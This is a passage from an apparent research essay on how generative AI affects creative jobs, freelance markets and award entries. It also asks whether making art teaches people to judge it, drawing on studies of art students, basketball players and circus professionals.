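So as long as employers still need some beginners, pay for the dying skill should rise. If demand falls so far that they need none, pay drops, but only to $16, because below that experienced Flash workers would do better to start again in web programming. These numbers are invented to illustrate how pay can stay within a fairly narrow range while a skill disappears.

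The 2025 published version of *The Death of a Technical Skill* counts the skills workers expected to gain on the job as part of their reward, alongside wages. That part of the reward collapsed in 2010, but wage figures don't include it. Older workers had less reason to leave because they had fewer years left to use a new skill.

The same could happen to drawing. If young artists stop learning to draw about as fast as studios stop paying for it, the going rate for a drawing could hold steady for years, so a studio that needed someone to repair generated pictures might discover the shortage only when it tried to hire. Older software offers a precedent. Agrawal, Kim and Tambe (2026) found in *From Mainframes to Machine Learning* that firms struggle to find the right skills when a technology is new, have less trouble as it spreads, and struggle again once it is old and only a few firms still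 depend on it.

However, Flash workers could move to other work unusually easily. The model assumes that the market for the other skill is so large that newcomers don't lower its pay, and web programming was growing. Much of the work done in Flash moved to HTML5, a newer standard for building web pages, and by the end of the period more than 30% of Flash vacancies also listed HTML5. The theatre musicians had to look for work during a depression, in hotels, restaurants and, to a small extent, radio. Illustrators' prospects will depend heavily on whether a related trade is growing.

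Horton and Tambe measured hiring and pay, not the quality of the work, so they can't show whether anyone's judgement suffered. Clients who paid for a game or an advertisement could still see whether it ran. Developers who moved from Flash to HTML5 went from making the old product to making the new one.

### What the new media still required people to do

A photographer in the 1850s had to pose the sitter, judge the light, prepare the plate, time the exposure and develop the picture. If the face came out too dark, he could change one of these things and try again. Someone who had never painted could learn to judge photographs this way. The studio musicians still played, and the HTML5 developers still wrote code and saw where it failed. In all three cases the old craft lost much of its market, but the new medium had its own craft, and people learned to judge the new work partly by making it.

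A generator may not require anything comparable. Its user can ask for a portrait by a window without deciding where the light falls, and ask for another if the first looks wrong. She may learn something from choosing and rewording, as Saharan and colleagues' Enthusiast argued, but the histories of photography, sound film and Flash don't show how much, because the skilled workers in them always had more to do than choose and reword.

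The snapshot camera is the closest precedent for generative tools. From 1888, Kodak owners could take pictures by pressing a button, then post the whole camera back to the factory to have them developed. Menick sees the spread of amateur photography as a revolution within a revolution, because anyone could now make a picture. But Kodak owners still chose where to stand and when to press the button, and they weren't hired to find faults in professionals' work.

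Cameras also made a narrower range of mistakes than generators do. A photograph of a building might be blurred or badly lit, but it would not have an extra window, whereas a generator can change the object itself, as one did with the Epic Games artist's sign tower. The comparison with photography is fair for someone like P14, who still draws the picture before AI adds colour, but much weaker for someone who has only typed a request.

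## Creative jobs and tasks since the arrival of generative tools

The pessimistic case starts with people making less by hand, but no statistic measures that directly. The amount of drawing done in a trade depends on how many people work in it, how long they work and how much of that time they spend drawing. If a studio cuts 10% of its illustrators, and the rest go from drawing for half the week to 30% of it, the total amount of drawing falls by 46% (from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27). Job counts could therefore miss most of the change, so evidence on what people do in their jobs matters at least as much.

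### Jobs lost in film, publishing and design

The economist Joseph Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, calculated that American creative industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Film and sound recording accounted for nearly half of the total. The film and television industry lost more than 100,000 jobs, almost a third of its workforce, and written publishing lost more than 70,000. Media employment had previously fallen this fast for this long only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and there is no general recession now. In June 2026, film and sound recording lost another 3,600 jobs while the US economy added 57,000 (Manfredi 2026, *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June*).

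Politano attributes some of this to causes other than AI. Hollywood companies have merged, producers have moved work abroad, and audiences have left traditional media for social media creators. Newspapers and magazines had been losing jobs for decades before ChatGPT. Outsiders also can't directly count the jobs AI has replaced, because media companies have reasons to keep quiet about using it. The public may object, and the companies want to protect their copyrights.

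He thinks perhaps the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every part of the digital arts industry is losing jobs while in-person entertainment keeps growing. This comparison doesn't distinguish AI from other causes very well. Hollywood also loses work, and concert halls don't, when teenagers watch influencers instead of films or a studio moves production overseas. Graphic design is more suggestive, because employment there had been fairly steady before the recent fall. Even so, a designer whose clients are magazines and film companies may lose work for the same reasons those clients lose business. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) makes the general point that if economic shocks explain part of the fall in jobs exposed to AI, the fall alone is hard to interpret.

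Only 8% of UK advertising agencies directly blamed AI for cutting staff, according to Creative Boom's *D&AD has a stark message for creatives*, which also lists mergers and cost-cutting among the causes. That figure may be too low if agencies are reluctant to admit replacing people with AI, but it could also be too high if some blame AI to avoid admitting they lost clients.

Industry figures are also a rough measure of creative work, because a film company's payroll includes accountants and drivers, while a designer who works for a bank counts as a bank employee. *Why Did the US Stop Tracking Its Trillion-Dollar Creative Economy?* (Córdova, 2026) reported that the Bureau of Economic Analysis stopped tracking the arts economy in February 2026. The bureau's figures on output might have helped to show whether fewer people now make as much film and design as before, or whether the industries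 are shrinking.

### Writers and illustrators on freelance platforms

Freelance platforms offer better evidence about cause because clients hire for short projects and can stop at any time, and because researchers can compare trades that a tool affects heavily with trades it barely affects. If writers' earnings fall by 8% after ChatGPT appears while other freelancers' earnings fall by 3%, researchers attribute the difference of 5 percentage points to ChatGPT, assuming that both groups' earnings would otherwise have changed by the same percentage.

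Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, a large marketplace for remote work, between January 2022 and April 2023. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, freelancers who sold writing, editing and proofreading got 2% fewer jobs a month than a comparison group and earned 5.2% less. In a similar comparison, freelancers who sold design, image and art services got 2.1% fewer jobs and also earned 5.2% less after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022.

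These losses are modest, since the average freelancer in the data earned around $200 a month on Upwork and 5.2% of that is about $10. But the researchers collected the profiles in April 2023 and could not see accounts that had already closed, so the sample leaves out some of the people who may have lost most.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to posts for work that depends more on manual skills. The Decoder reports that the data covered 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023 and that posts for writing alone fell by about 30%. Posts for image creation fell by 17%, according to the summary in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025).

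A 21% fall in posts and a 2% fall in jobs per freelancer can both be right if nearly a fifth of the freelancers leave, because those who stay then have almost as much work each as before. Flash specialists left at about that rate. Demirci and colleagues found that competition for the remaining posts increased, which suggests that writers left more slowly.

The early evidence on images is mixed. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) describes a 2023 study of Upwork that found a clear drop in demand for text and code but none for images, presumably because image tools could do so little at the time. The image result is therefore a poor guide to what has happened since.

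Hui and colleagues found no sign that skilled freelancers were safer than the rest, whether they judged skill by past earnings, hourly rates or ratings. They found some evidence that the best freelancers lost most, which fits what Kogan and colleagues found for earlier technologies. The size of the difference is unclear. *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports an extra 1.7% fall in monthly income for each additional 1% of past earnings. Taken literally, this means that someone who had earned 10% more than a colleague would lose a further 17% of their income. That is hard to believe, since it is more than three times the average loss.

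### What clients bought next

*AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports that studies of freelance platforms found falls of 20% to 50% in demand for skills that AI easily replaces, such as writing and translation. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) examined payments by thousands of firms that use Ramp, an expense management service. Among firms that were buying from freelance marketplaces in early 2022, before ChatGPT, the marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

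More than half of the firms that used freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. Some would have stopped anyway, since a firm that needed a logo in 2022 may not have needed another in 2025. The figures also cover all freelance work, not just creative work. Spending at the firms most reliant on freelancers may already have been falling before ChatGPT came out.

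*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI and Upwork published in November, compares what people do in ChatGPT with the jobs clients post on Upwork. In the two years to early 2025, posts for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of posts overall, while posts for video and animation rose.

| Type of work | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 | Change from a year earlier (percentage points) |
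|---|---|---|
| Video and animation | 9.98% | +1.38 |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.47% | −0.14 |
| Web and mobile design | 5.16% | −0.68 |
| Content writing | 1.27% | −0.57 |

In 43 of 63 categories, either the work was relatively common in ChatGPT use and lost share on Upwork, or it was relatively uncommon and gained share. That is more than the roughly half expected by chance, but 20 categories don't fit the pattern. The comparison is descriptive and can't show that ChatGPT caused the changes. A category can also gain share while its total work falls, if the whole market shrinks. OpenAI sells the AI and Upwork makes its money from freelancers, so both companies have a financial interest in the result.

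So far, demand for finished video seems to have held up better than demand for finished text. This may be because a client can paste a ChatGPT draft straight onto a website, while someone still has to edit and assemble a usable video. If so, the difference could disappear as video generators improve.

Prices can fall even where jobs survive. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025, 21 of whom used generative AI in their work. One graphic designer said that a logo which used to take three to five days now took AI 15 minutes at most. Another freelancer said his peers had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for under five dollars, but people now did it for one, two or three. He blamed underbidding newcomers first, and AI and template sites second. A third said clients justified lower offers by telling her "I can do this with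 AI, too", a tactic that works whether or not the client really could.

### Less making inside the jobs that remain

Adobe, which sells Photoshop and generative tools, has the most detailed recent evidence on how creative tasks are divided between people and AI. *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports the company's April 2026 survey of 1,433 creative professionals and hobbyists in the US and UK. Among American photography professionals, 57.6% reported substantial use of generative AI to remove distracting objects from backgrounds, and 50.0% to combine several images into one, but only 8.1% to set up cameras and lights. The survey included just 403 American professionals across all disciplines, so the photographers must have been a small group, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Handing retouching to AI removes only part of a photographer's job but all of a specialist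 retoucher's.

Adobe argues that AI has taken over parts of the beginning and end of projects, while the middle, where people select, direct and deal with clients, has grown. That would mean creative workers spend more of their time supervising and less making things. But Adobe ran its survey only once, so the claim of growth relies on interviewees' accounts of how their work had changed. The interviews also revealed limits on the use of AI. One art director's team was allowed to use it to mock up people in a storyboard but never to generate people for a finished advertisement, so somebody still had to photograph or draw them. At the lower end of the market, some designers were making fewer social media posts because clients generated their own and accepted the mediocre results.

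The company's main finding is that US job postings for creative professionals rose by 8% between September 2025 and April 2026, from roughly 10,500 to 11,300. This is very weak evidence, because the first count came from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, and the second from a different supplier, Revelio Labs, after Indeed changed its policy. The switch could easily account for an 8% difference. The same problem affects the rise in the share of postings that ask for AI skills, from 10% to 15%. The April figure is still informative by itself, since it means that 85% of postings for creative jobs did not explicitly require AI skills.

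Adobe's respondents seem much more enthusiastic about AI than the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed. In Adobe's survey, 84.8% of American professionals felt positive about AI's effect on brainstorming, while 85% of Jiang's sample never used generative AI. Brainstorming with a chatbot is a mild use, and Adobe's respondents did not know who was running the survey, but the gap suggests that neither sample represents creative workers in general.

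Clients are also doing part of the designer's job. *Expertise, Identity, and the Blurring of Everyday Work* (Dowsett, 2026), based on 100 interviews about British design carried out in two phases, uses the term "creative trespassing" for people in one field who use generative AI to do the work of another, as when a client arrives with designs instead of a problem. Similarly, a graphic designer in Hasan's study said that clients now generated an idea with AI and sent it as the brief, and she had to redo it in her own way.

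*From Producing to Validating* draws on interviews from an ongoing study in which freelancers reported that clients generate routine text with AI, dislike how machine-written it sounds, and hire someone to fix it for less than they once paid for original writing. Content writers then spend hours removing errors that they used to spend practising writing. The paper predicts that better models will automate the corrections too, leaving writers without their old craft or a new one to replace it.

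The pay figures from Upwork look more encouraging. Earlier Upwork research, which Chin and colleagues summarise, found growing demand for complex services that include reviewing and correcting AI output, while small jobs running an AI tool became more common but paid less. In the new data, hourly rates on AI-related posts were about 1.5% higher than on similar posts, and people hired for them worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. But "AI-related" covers everything from building chatbots to producing video, so high pay for programmers could easily mask low pay for proofreaders in these averages. Separate figures for correction work would settle much of the disagreement.

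### People who make things for the first time

Counts of lost jobs leave out people who can now produce things they couldn't before. According to Chin and colleagues, OpenAI's research found that 43.5% of work-related ChatGPT messages tied to a particular occupation concerned tasks from an occupation other than the user's own. For example, a café owner who now writes her own menu text and designs a poster may never have been able to afford a copywriter or a designer. In that case nobody lost a job because of her work, and employment statistics don't record it.

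Controlled experiments confirm that the tools help. In Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang's 2023 experiment, which Hasan cites, professionals with degrees finished writing tasks in 40% less time with ChatGPT, and the quality of their writing rose by 18%. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that on simple tasks, beginners tend to gain the most. They also warn that some of the gain may be "passive pasting", in which people submit the AI's output unchanged. This may not matter to a client such as a café owner, but it should matter a great deal to a manager who wants to know whether a junior writer has improved, because the text would look just as good if the junior had learned nothing.

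More than 70% of the experiments in that review used simple, well-defined tasks. For complex tasks, the evidence on who benefits was mixed. Dowsett found a hint of the same unevenness in a preliminary survey of 209 creative workers, conducted before ChatGPT came out. The more confident people were in their own creative ability, the less useful they thought AI creativity tools would be.

Many people want to turn this new ability into a career. Adobe estimates that twelve million American adults are training to move into creative work within two years. Of these, 93% come from other kinds of job and 56% have no formal creative education. About three quarters consider generative AI very or extremely important to their plans. The estimate comes from a single survey in October 2025, so it can't show whether more people have this ambition than before the tools arrived. Twelve million is about three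 times the number of existing creative professionals and students in creative subjects combined. If even a third of the trainees found creative work, the profession would at least double in size, but creative employment is falling.

Generative tools can lead newcomers to develop skill. Someone who would never have tried design might generate posters, dislike them and start to learn about type, gaining expertise because of the tool. Adobe's researchers also spoke to a creative director who draws more than he used to because using AI had reminded him why he became a designer. Neither case shows up in a comparison of professionals before and after 2022. But nobody has measured how many newcomers who generate posters go on to learn how to make them.

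### Better stories that resemble one another

In a well-known experiment published in *Science Advances* in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested how AI ideas affect writers. Participants first listed words as unrelated to one another as possible, a common test of one kind of creativity. They then wrote very short stories. One group worked alone, another could get one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could get up to five. Other people rated the stories.

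Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average. The less creative writers gained most, while those who had scored well on a creativity test gained little. But these stories were also more similar to one another than stories written alone. Each writer therefore had a reason to ask for help, even though the collection became less varied.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed studies up to 2025 and concluded that the same trade-off appears across different fields, with AI improving individual creative performance but reducing collective diversity. This supports the finding more broadly than an exact repeat of the experiment would, although the studies differ in their tasks and in how they measure variety.

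A supervisor who reviews one piece of work at a time can easily miss the loss of variety. Suppose ten writers ask the same model for a story set at sea, and six of them get a lonely lighthouse keeper. A reader who sees one of the six may think it a fine idea, and only an editor who reads all ten will notice the repetition. Creative Boom recounts that D&AD's researchers saw something similar when they typed "ketchup" into an image model and got Heinz almost every time.

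One creative director told Adobe that his team comes up with ideas first, then gives the brief to an AI and starts again if it produces any of the same ones. This test works only if the team has ideas of its own to compare. *Young creative ideas may be threatened by overuse of AI* (Psihogios, 2026) quotes a strategist who said that many entries at the 2026 Young Lions, an advertising competition for people early in their careers, used ideas straight from ChatGPT and were repetitive. He did not give a count, and he may have spotted only the clumsiest uses.

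### AI among award winners

D&AD, a British charity, runs some of the best-known awards in design and advertising. Its *AI & Creativity Report 2026*, sponsored by Shutterstock Studios, draws on conversations with 197 creative leaders and an analysis of more than 10,000 award entries. AdNews' *AI is faster and cheaper but still produces average creative* gives the main figures. Entrants declared some use of AI in 27.6% of the 2026 entries, more than twice the share a year earlier. Among entries that declared AI, 56.2% used generative AI, compared with 44.7% of winners that declared AI. Winners were more likely to have used AI in an assisting role.

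Generative entries made up 56.2% of the entries that declared AI use but took 44.7% of the prizes won by that group. These percentages imply that an entry using generative AI was about 37% less likely to win than one using only other kinds of AI, since (44.7/56.2) ÷ (55.3/43.8) = 0.63. D&AD sees the results as support for its view that AI used as a shortcut produces average work, while skilled people who use it to refine their craft do better.

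The same pattern could appear even if generative AI did not affect quality. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 entries that declare AI, strong agencies submit 200, use generative AI in 40% of them and win with 25%. Weaker agencies submit 800, use generative AI in 60% and win with 2.5%. Within each group, the tool does not affect the chance of winning.

| | Entries | Entries using generative AI | Winners | Winners using generative AI |
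|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agencies | 200 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Weaker agencies | 800 | 480 | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 560 (56%) | 70 | 32 (46%) |

The invented totals are very close to the real ones only because the better agencies use the tool less. They might use it less because their clients forbid it in finished advertisements or because they can afford photographers. Differences between categories could have the same effect if generative AI is common in those where few entries win.

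Entrants also reported their own use of AI, and an agency that fears the jury's disapproval may leave it out. Juries that knew an entry had used AI may have marked it down for that reason alone. The comparison covers only entries that declared AI, so it can't show whether they did better or worse than the 72.4% that declared none. A fair test would give similar teams the same brief, assign the tools at random and hide from the judges which teams had used them.

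## Whether making things teaches people to judge them

Illustrators who draw less will become worse at supervising generative tools only if drawing helps teach people to judge drawings. Most of the evidence on this predates those tools and comes from art schools, basketball courts and circuses. Much of it compares people who make or do something with people who only watch.

### How making could teach judgement

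Suppose an illustrator is painting a street at dusk, and the dark figure in the foreground gets lost against the wall behind it. She lightens the wall and the figure stands out. Because she changed nothing else, she knows the wall was too dark. After thousands of small trials like this, she can look at someone else's picture, notice that a figure is hard to see, and suspect that the background is too close to it in brightness.

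Someone who asks an image generator to try again may get a new wall, a new lamp and a new figure all at once. The second picture may be better, but they can't tell which change improved it. The Skeptic in Saharan and colleagues' paper accepts that prompting can be a struggle, but thinks it mostly teaches people how to manage the system. The paper also cites research on creative coding classes, where students write programs to make art. When the tools were too fast and smooth, students might "only be able to express directorial agency rather than learned craft".

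This argument is weaker against tools that can make one change at a time. If a generator lightened the wall on request and left everything else alone, the illustrator could run the same trial without painting. She would still not have made the choices already fixed in the first image, such as where to put the lamp.

If the argument is right, people who make pictures should notice things that others miss and know what caused them. Psychologists have studied what artists notice far more than whether they can explain it.

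### What art students can see

In 2001 the psychologist Aaron Kozbelt compared art students with students of other subjects. The art students did better at drawing tasks and at four tasks that involved no drawing: identifying out-of-focus pictures, recognising objects from fragments, finding simple shapes hidden in complicated patterns, and mentally rotating objects. According to *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025), Kozbelt thought that long experience of planning and making pictures had taught artists to analyse the structure of what they saw.

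People who did well on the visual tasks also tended to draw well. When Kozbelt allowed for this overlap, the artists' visual advantage looked like part of their advantage in drawing. This could be because drawing required people to develop visual skills, or because people with unusually good visual skills found drawing easy, enjoyed it and applied to art school.

Some of Kozbelt's own results point towards selection. In *Can Art Change the Way We See?*, a review of research on artists' vision, Benear, Sunday and colleagues note that his fourth-year art students did no better overall than his first-years. If art school produced the advantage, three more years of training should have made a difference. *Artists as Experts in Visual Cognition* (Chamberlain, Drake and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison with 42 art students and 37 others. The art students were already ahead on several visual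 tasks in the first two weeks of their course. But 35 of the 42 had been drawing at least a few times a week for two years, so they may have learned from drawing before they arrived.

*Learning to See by Learning to Draw* (Chamberlain, Kozbelt and colleagues, 2019) tested those 42 students repeatedly over five months of a course with eight hours of drawing instruction a week, plus homework. Their drawings improved by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. They got faster at mentally rotating objects and finding hidden shapes, but no better at identifying blurred pictures or resisting visual illusions. Their accuracy at rotation fell slightly, so they may have been rushing. Because they did the same kinds of task three times and the study had no comparison group, it is unclear how much of the gain came from practice at the tests.

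The students whose drawing improved most did not gain the most on the visual tasks, as they should have if drawing had improved their vision. This test was weak, however, because the statistical model found almost no difference between students in how fast their drawing improved, so there was very little variation for gains on the visual tasks to correlate with.

Two earlier studies did have comparison groups. In one, people who took an 11-week course in drawing and painting drew better afterwards but were no less susceptible to visual illusions. In the other, 64 art students who took a year-long course with a lot of portraiture got no better at recognising faces than the comparison group. The students in both studies had chosen to study art. Benear and colleagues found no experiment that randomly assigned people to art training or some other training. Random assignment would separate the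 effect of drawing from the traits of people who take it up.

Even a clear result would not show that making things improves creative judgement, because rotating blocks in one's head is a very different skill. Being able to do it might help someone notice that a building's perspective is wrong, but it wouldn't help them much in deciding whether a portrait is dull.

### Learning to judge by looking

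People can learn to notice faults in things that nobody makes by hand. Benear and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, became better at spotting it than untrained people. They also review courses in which medical students looked at and discussed paintings. After one course, the students made more observations about photographs of patients. In another case, students who had ordinary clinical training improved more at diagnostic observation than those who took the art course. Practice at looking may therefore work best when people practise on the thing they will have to judge.

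The same may be true of art. In a 1995 eye-movement study, gallery owners and other experienced viewers scanned paintings more widely than novices did, much as artists did. The study didn't test whether scanning more widely made them better judges.

For *Learning to See by Learning to Draw*, six drawing tutors and ten students who were not artists sorted more than 150 still-life drawings into seven grades. All the judges had the same list of questions, such as whether the drawing kept a consistent viewpoint. The two groups' average grades correlated at 0.81, so the non-artists' grades could account for about two thirds of the variation in the tutors' grades.

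In a second task, students traced a photograph of an elephant with only 40 short strips of tape, so they had to decide which lines mattered most. The correlation was 0.58, and the shared variation fell to about a third. Non-artists seem to judge a drawing much as tutors do when they know what to look for and can check it against familiar objects. They agree with tutors less when quality depends on what the artist chose to leave out. Averaging over ten people also hides individual mistakes, which a client reviewing a picture alone could still make.

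### Learning by living among makers

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that someone can understand a practice deeply without being able to do it. They call this understanding interactional expertise, and the ability to do the practice contributory expertise. Interactional expertise is fluency in practitioners' language, including much that they never spell out, and it comes from spending a long time with them. Collins developed the idea while studying physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. According to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, he became so immersed in their culture and language that he could essentially pass as one of them.

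Collins and his colleagues test interactional expertise with an imitation game, which *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) explains step by step. In one version, a blind judge sends written questions to two people she cannot identify. One is blind and answers honestly, while the other is sighted and pretends to be blind, and the judge has to say which is which. The researchers then reverse the roles, so that a blind person tries to convince a sighted judge that he is sighted. Blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind, probably because blind people spend their lives listening to sighted people talk, while most sighted people rarely talk to anyone blind.

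In the original design, judges wrote their own questions, so some pretenders faced harder ones than others, and the analysis did not account for people who played several roles. Arsal and colleagues instead had eight blind and eight sighted people describe what they would think about when crossing a street, once honestly and once while pretending to belong to the other group. New judges, including sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around safely, then read the descriptions one at a time. The team concluded that people can pick up another group's unspoken knowledge through immersion.

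Ribeiro and Lima objected to the idea, arguing that deep understanding has to come from practice. They also thought that the imitation game measured the judges more than the pretenders. Colour-blind judges, for example, know that other people wrongly imagine them reading traffic lights by the position of the lamps, and can use this to catch a pretender. In *A thousand words is worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) accepted that judges affect the result, but replied that colour-blind people could only have learned what others imagine by talking to them. Ribeiro and Lima had doubted this ability to learn through talk.

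Collins and Evans seem to have the stronger argument in that exchange, but the imitation game tests only what people can say. A client who could pass as an illustrator in a written conversation might still overlook the changed sign tower in the Epic Games picture. The blind people had also been immersed among the sighted for decades, whereas someone who works alone with a generator spends no time among illustrators.

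Collins and Evans also hold that the language of an activity depends on somebody doing it. A person can understand tennis without playing it, but there would be no language of tennis without tennis players. Similarly, an art director who can't draw could learn a great deal from a studio full of illustrators, but much less from one where nobody drew.

### Editors, conductors, directors and critics

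Editors, the usual example of people who judge well what they don't make, generally write and rewrite sentences all day. Maxwell Perkins, who edited F. Scott Fitzgerald and Ernest Hemingway, never published a novel, but he had been a newspaper reporter. An editor who suggests cutting a chapter also reads the next draft and finds out whether the cut worked, so she gets some of the education that the illustrator got from repainting the wall.

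Conductors and film directors can judge performances they couldn't give themselves. A conductor who can't play the oboe can still hear that it is flat, though most conductors have trained on some instrument. A director who can't act can see that a scene is lifeless and ask for another take. A critic's task is easier in one respect, because she has to say what is wrong with a film but doesn't have to fix it.

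All these people except the critic work with a maker who has the skills they lack. If a conductor says the oboe is flat, the oboist works out whether the cause is the reed or the breath and corrects it. If an editor says the middle of a novel drags, the novelist may reply that the problem is in the opening. The maker does much of the diagnosis and nearly all the correction, and can tell the supervisor when she is wrong.

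Someone who uses a generator alone has no such partner. She can type that the figure looks lost, but if the new picture has the same fault, she has to work out why herself. The success of editors and directors is therefore good evidence that people can choose between options and notice faults without being able to make the work themselves, but much weaker evidence that they could supervise a tool without help. Famous editors and directors are also a biased sample, since an editor who failed because she didn't understand writing would not have become famous.

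### Basketball players and people who watch basketball

In sport, researchers can compare people who have watched a game for years and also play it with people who have only watched. In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008), Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues showed videos of free shots to ten professional players, ten expert watchers (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten novices. The videos stopped at different points, some before the ball had left the player's hand. Participants had to say whether the ball would go in or answer that they didn't know.

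| | Right | Wrong | Didn't know | Right when they gave a definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Expert watchers | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

Years of watching seem to have made the coaches and journalists more willing to answer but not more accurate. With ten people in a group, though, the difference between them and the novices could be chance. The players did better partly because they could read the shooter's body before the ball was in the air.

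Players may have had sharper eyes to begin with, but there is some evidence that practice itself can help. Aglioti and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who learned an unfamiliar movement became better at recognising it by sight, even when they had practised without watching themselves.

Once the video showed the ball close to the basket, watchers and novices rarely misjudged the shot. This matters for pictures because a supervisor usually sees only the finished image and has no hand movements to read. The players' advantage may carry over better to judging a half-finished sketch, where someone who has drawn many might see that the pose will fail.

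### Whether former experts make better leaders

Basketball coaches have to work out why a team is losing and change how it plays, so their results are some evidence of how well they diagnose and correct problems. *Why Do Leaders Matter?* (Goodall, Kahn and Oswald, 2008) used data from 15,000 professional games to compare coaches' results with their own records as players. A coach's success was strongly related to how good he had been as a player about twenty years earlier. The paper describes the effect as large, and it appeared within 12 months of a coach's arrival.

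Amanda Goodall also found that hospitals run by doctors tended to score higher for quality than hospitals run by professional managers. But this may be because the best hospitals find it easier to attract doctors who want to run them. The basketball data are more convincing because they show what happened after a new coach arrived.

Neither study isolates judgement, because players may work harder for a former star and doctors may find it easier to recruit other doctors. The studies also don't show what happens to someone who never learned the work, since even a coach with a modest playing record has played a lot of basketball.

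If former skill does help, the basketball result is encouraging for experienced illustrators, because the coaches still benefited from what they had learned long after they stopped playing professionally. It is less encouraging for beginners, who may never gain the experience to draw on twenty years later.

### Circus managers who used to perform

A study of circuses found something different. In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) asked 339 circus professionals to watch videos of new acts and predict how much audiences would like them. The professionals were 177 performers, 120 managers and 42 people who did both jobs, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who’s the Better Judge of a Good Idea*. Berg then compared their predictions with the reactions of 13,248 members of the public.

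Performers predicted the success of other people's acts better than managers did, mainly because they recognised when an unusual act would be popular. However, they overrated their own acts. Managers did no better than a group of 150 lay people, and people who both managed and performed fell between the managers and the performers. According to Lee (2016), in an article for Stanford's business school, most of the managers had once been performers, so past experience of making acts evidently didn't guarantee good judgement of new ones.

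Berg thought that performers were more open to unusual ideas because they spent their time inventing them, while managers compared each new act with what had worked before. To test this, he randomly assigned people either to think up new products or to write criteria for judging them. Everyone then ranked four other product ideas that consumers had already rated. The consultancy borisgloger's *Who Recognizes the Truly Good Ideas?* reports that 77% of those who had spent six minutes inventing products picked the best idea, compared with 51% of those who had written criteria.

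Six minutes is too short to learn a craft, so the benefit must have come from a change in how people were thinking. The best of the four ideas was also highly unusual, so the inventors could have done better because they liked novelty more, without being better judges. If Berg is right about the cause, an art director who never draws could still keep much of the benefit by thinking up her own ideas before looking at a generator's. She might lose it if she spends all day approving pictures against a checklist.

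Berg's and Goodall's results may both be right because the jobs they studied differ. The circus managers in Berg's study had to predict what the public would like, which an audience member can do reasonably well. A coach has to work out what is going wrong and fix it. Skill at making things could matter little for predicting taste and a lot for coaching, but no study has compared the two directly.

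### Which steps of supervision depend on making

The evidence that people can manage a step without being able to make the work themselves is strongest for choosing among finished works. The non-artists who graded still lifes agreed closely with drawing tutors, and lay people did as well as circus managers. People also seem able to learn to notice faults by looking, at least when they see plenty of examples and find out whether they were right. A generator supplies the examples but doesn't show which of them contain faults.

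None of these studies tested whether people could find the cause of a fault in a picture or a piece of writing. They therefore leave untested the friction argument's central claim, that an illustrator who repaints a wall learns above all what causes faults. Someone who corrects a picture by giving instructions instead of drawing might need only the right diagnosis and a tool that carries out the instructions accurately.

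An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could randomly assign beginners to spend a year drawing, comparing finished pictures, or watching and talking with illustrators in a studio without drawing. At the end, everyone would choose the best of several pictures, mark faults the researchers had planted, explain what caused them, and tell an illustrator how to fix them. If the friction argument is right, the group that drew should have its largest lead in explaining causes, but if Collins and Evans are right, the studio group should do about as well as the group that drew.

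Such an experiment would need to be much larger than most studies of artists, which often have fewer than 20 people per group. Benear and colleagues cite the psychologist Uri Simonsohn's estimate that a study needs about 46 people per group even to show that men weigh more than women.

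## How experts and lay people judge and direct AI-made work

Drawing students and circus performers offer only indirect evidence about generative tools. Several research teams have gathered direct evidence by giving AI-made text or images to trained and untrained people. Their experiments measure different abilities, and a person can have one without another. For example, a reader may prefer the better of two stories without realising that a machine wrote one of them, or may recognise the machine's story but not know how to improve it.

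### Which text trained and untrained readers prefer

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, compared how well 28 writers and three AI models imitated 50 well-known authors, from Virginia Woolf to Sally Rooney, in passages of 200 to 450 words. Nearly all the writers had taken, or were taking, a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing at a leading American university. For each author, the writers received twenty sample extracts, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old, received the same instructions.

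In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the existing model further. They made a separate version for each of 30 living authors, trained on the author's complete books except for the passage to be imitated.

The 28 writers then served as expert judges alongside 131 college-educated lay readers, but never judged their own work. Judges saw a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which. Three experts and five lay readers judged each pair, and each group's verdict was its majority vote.

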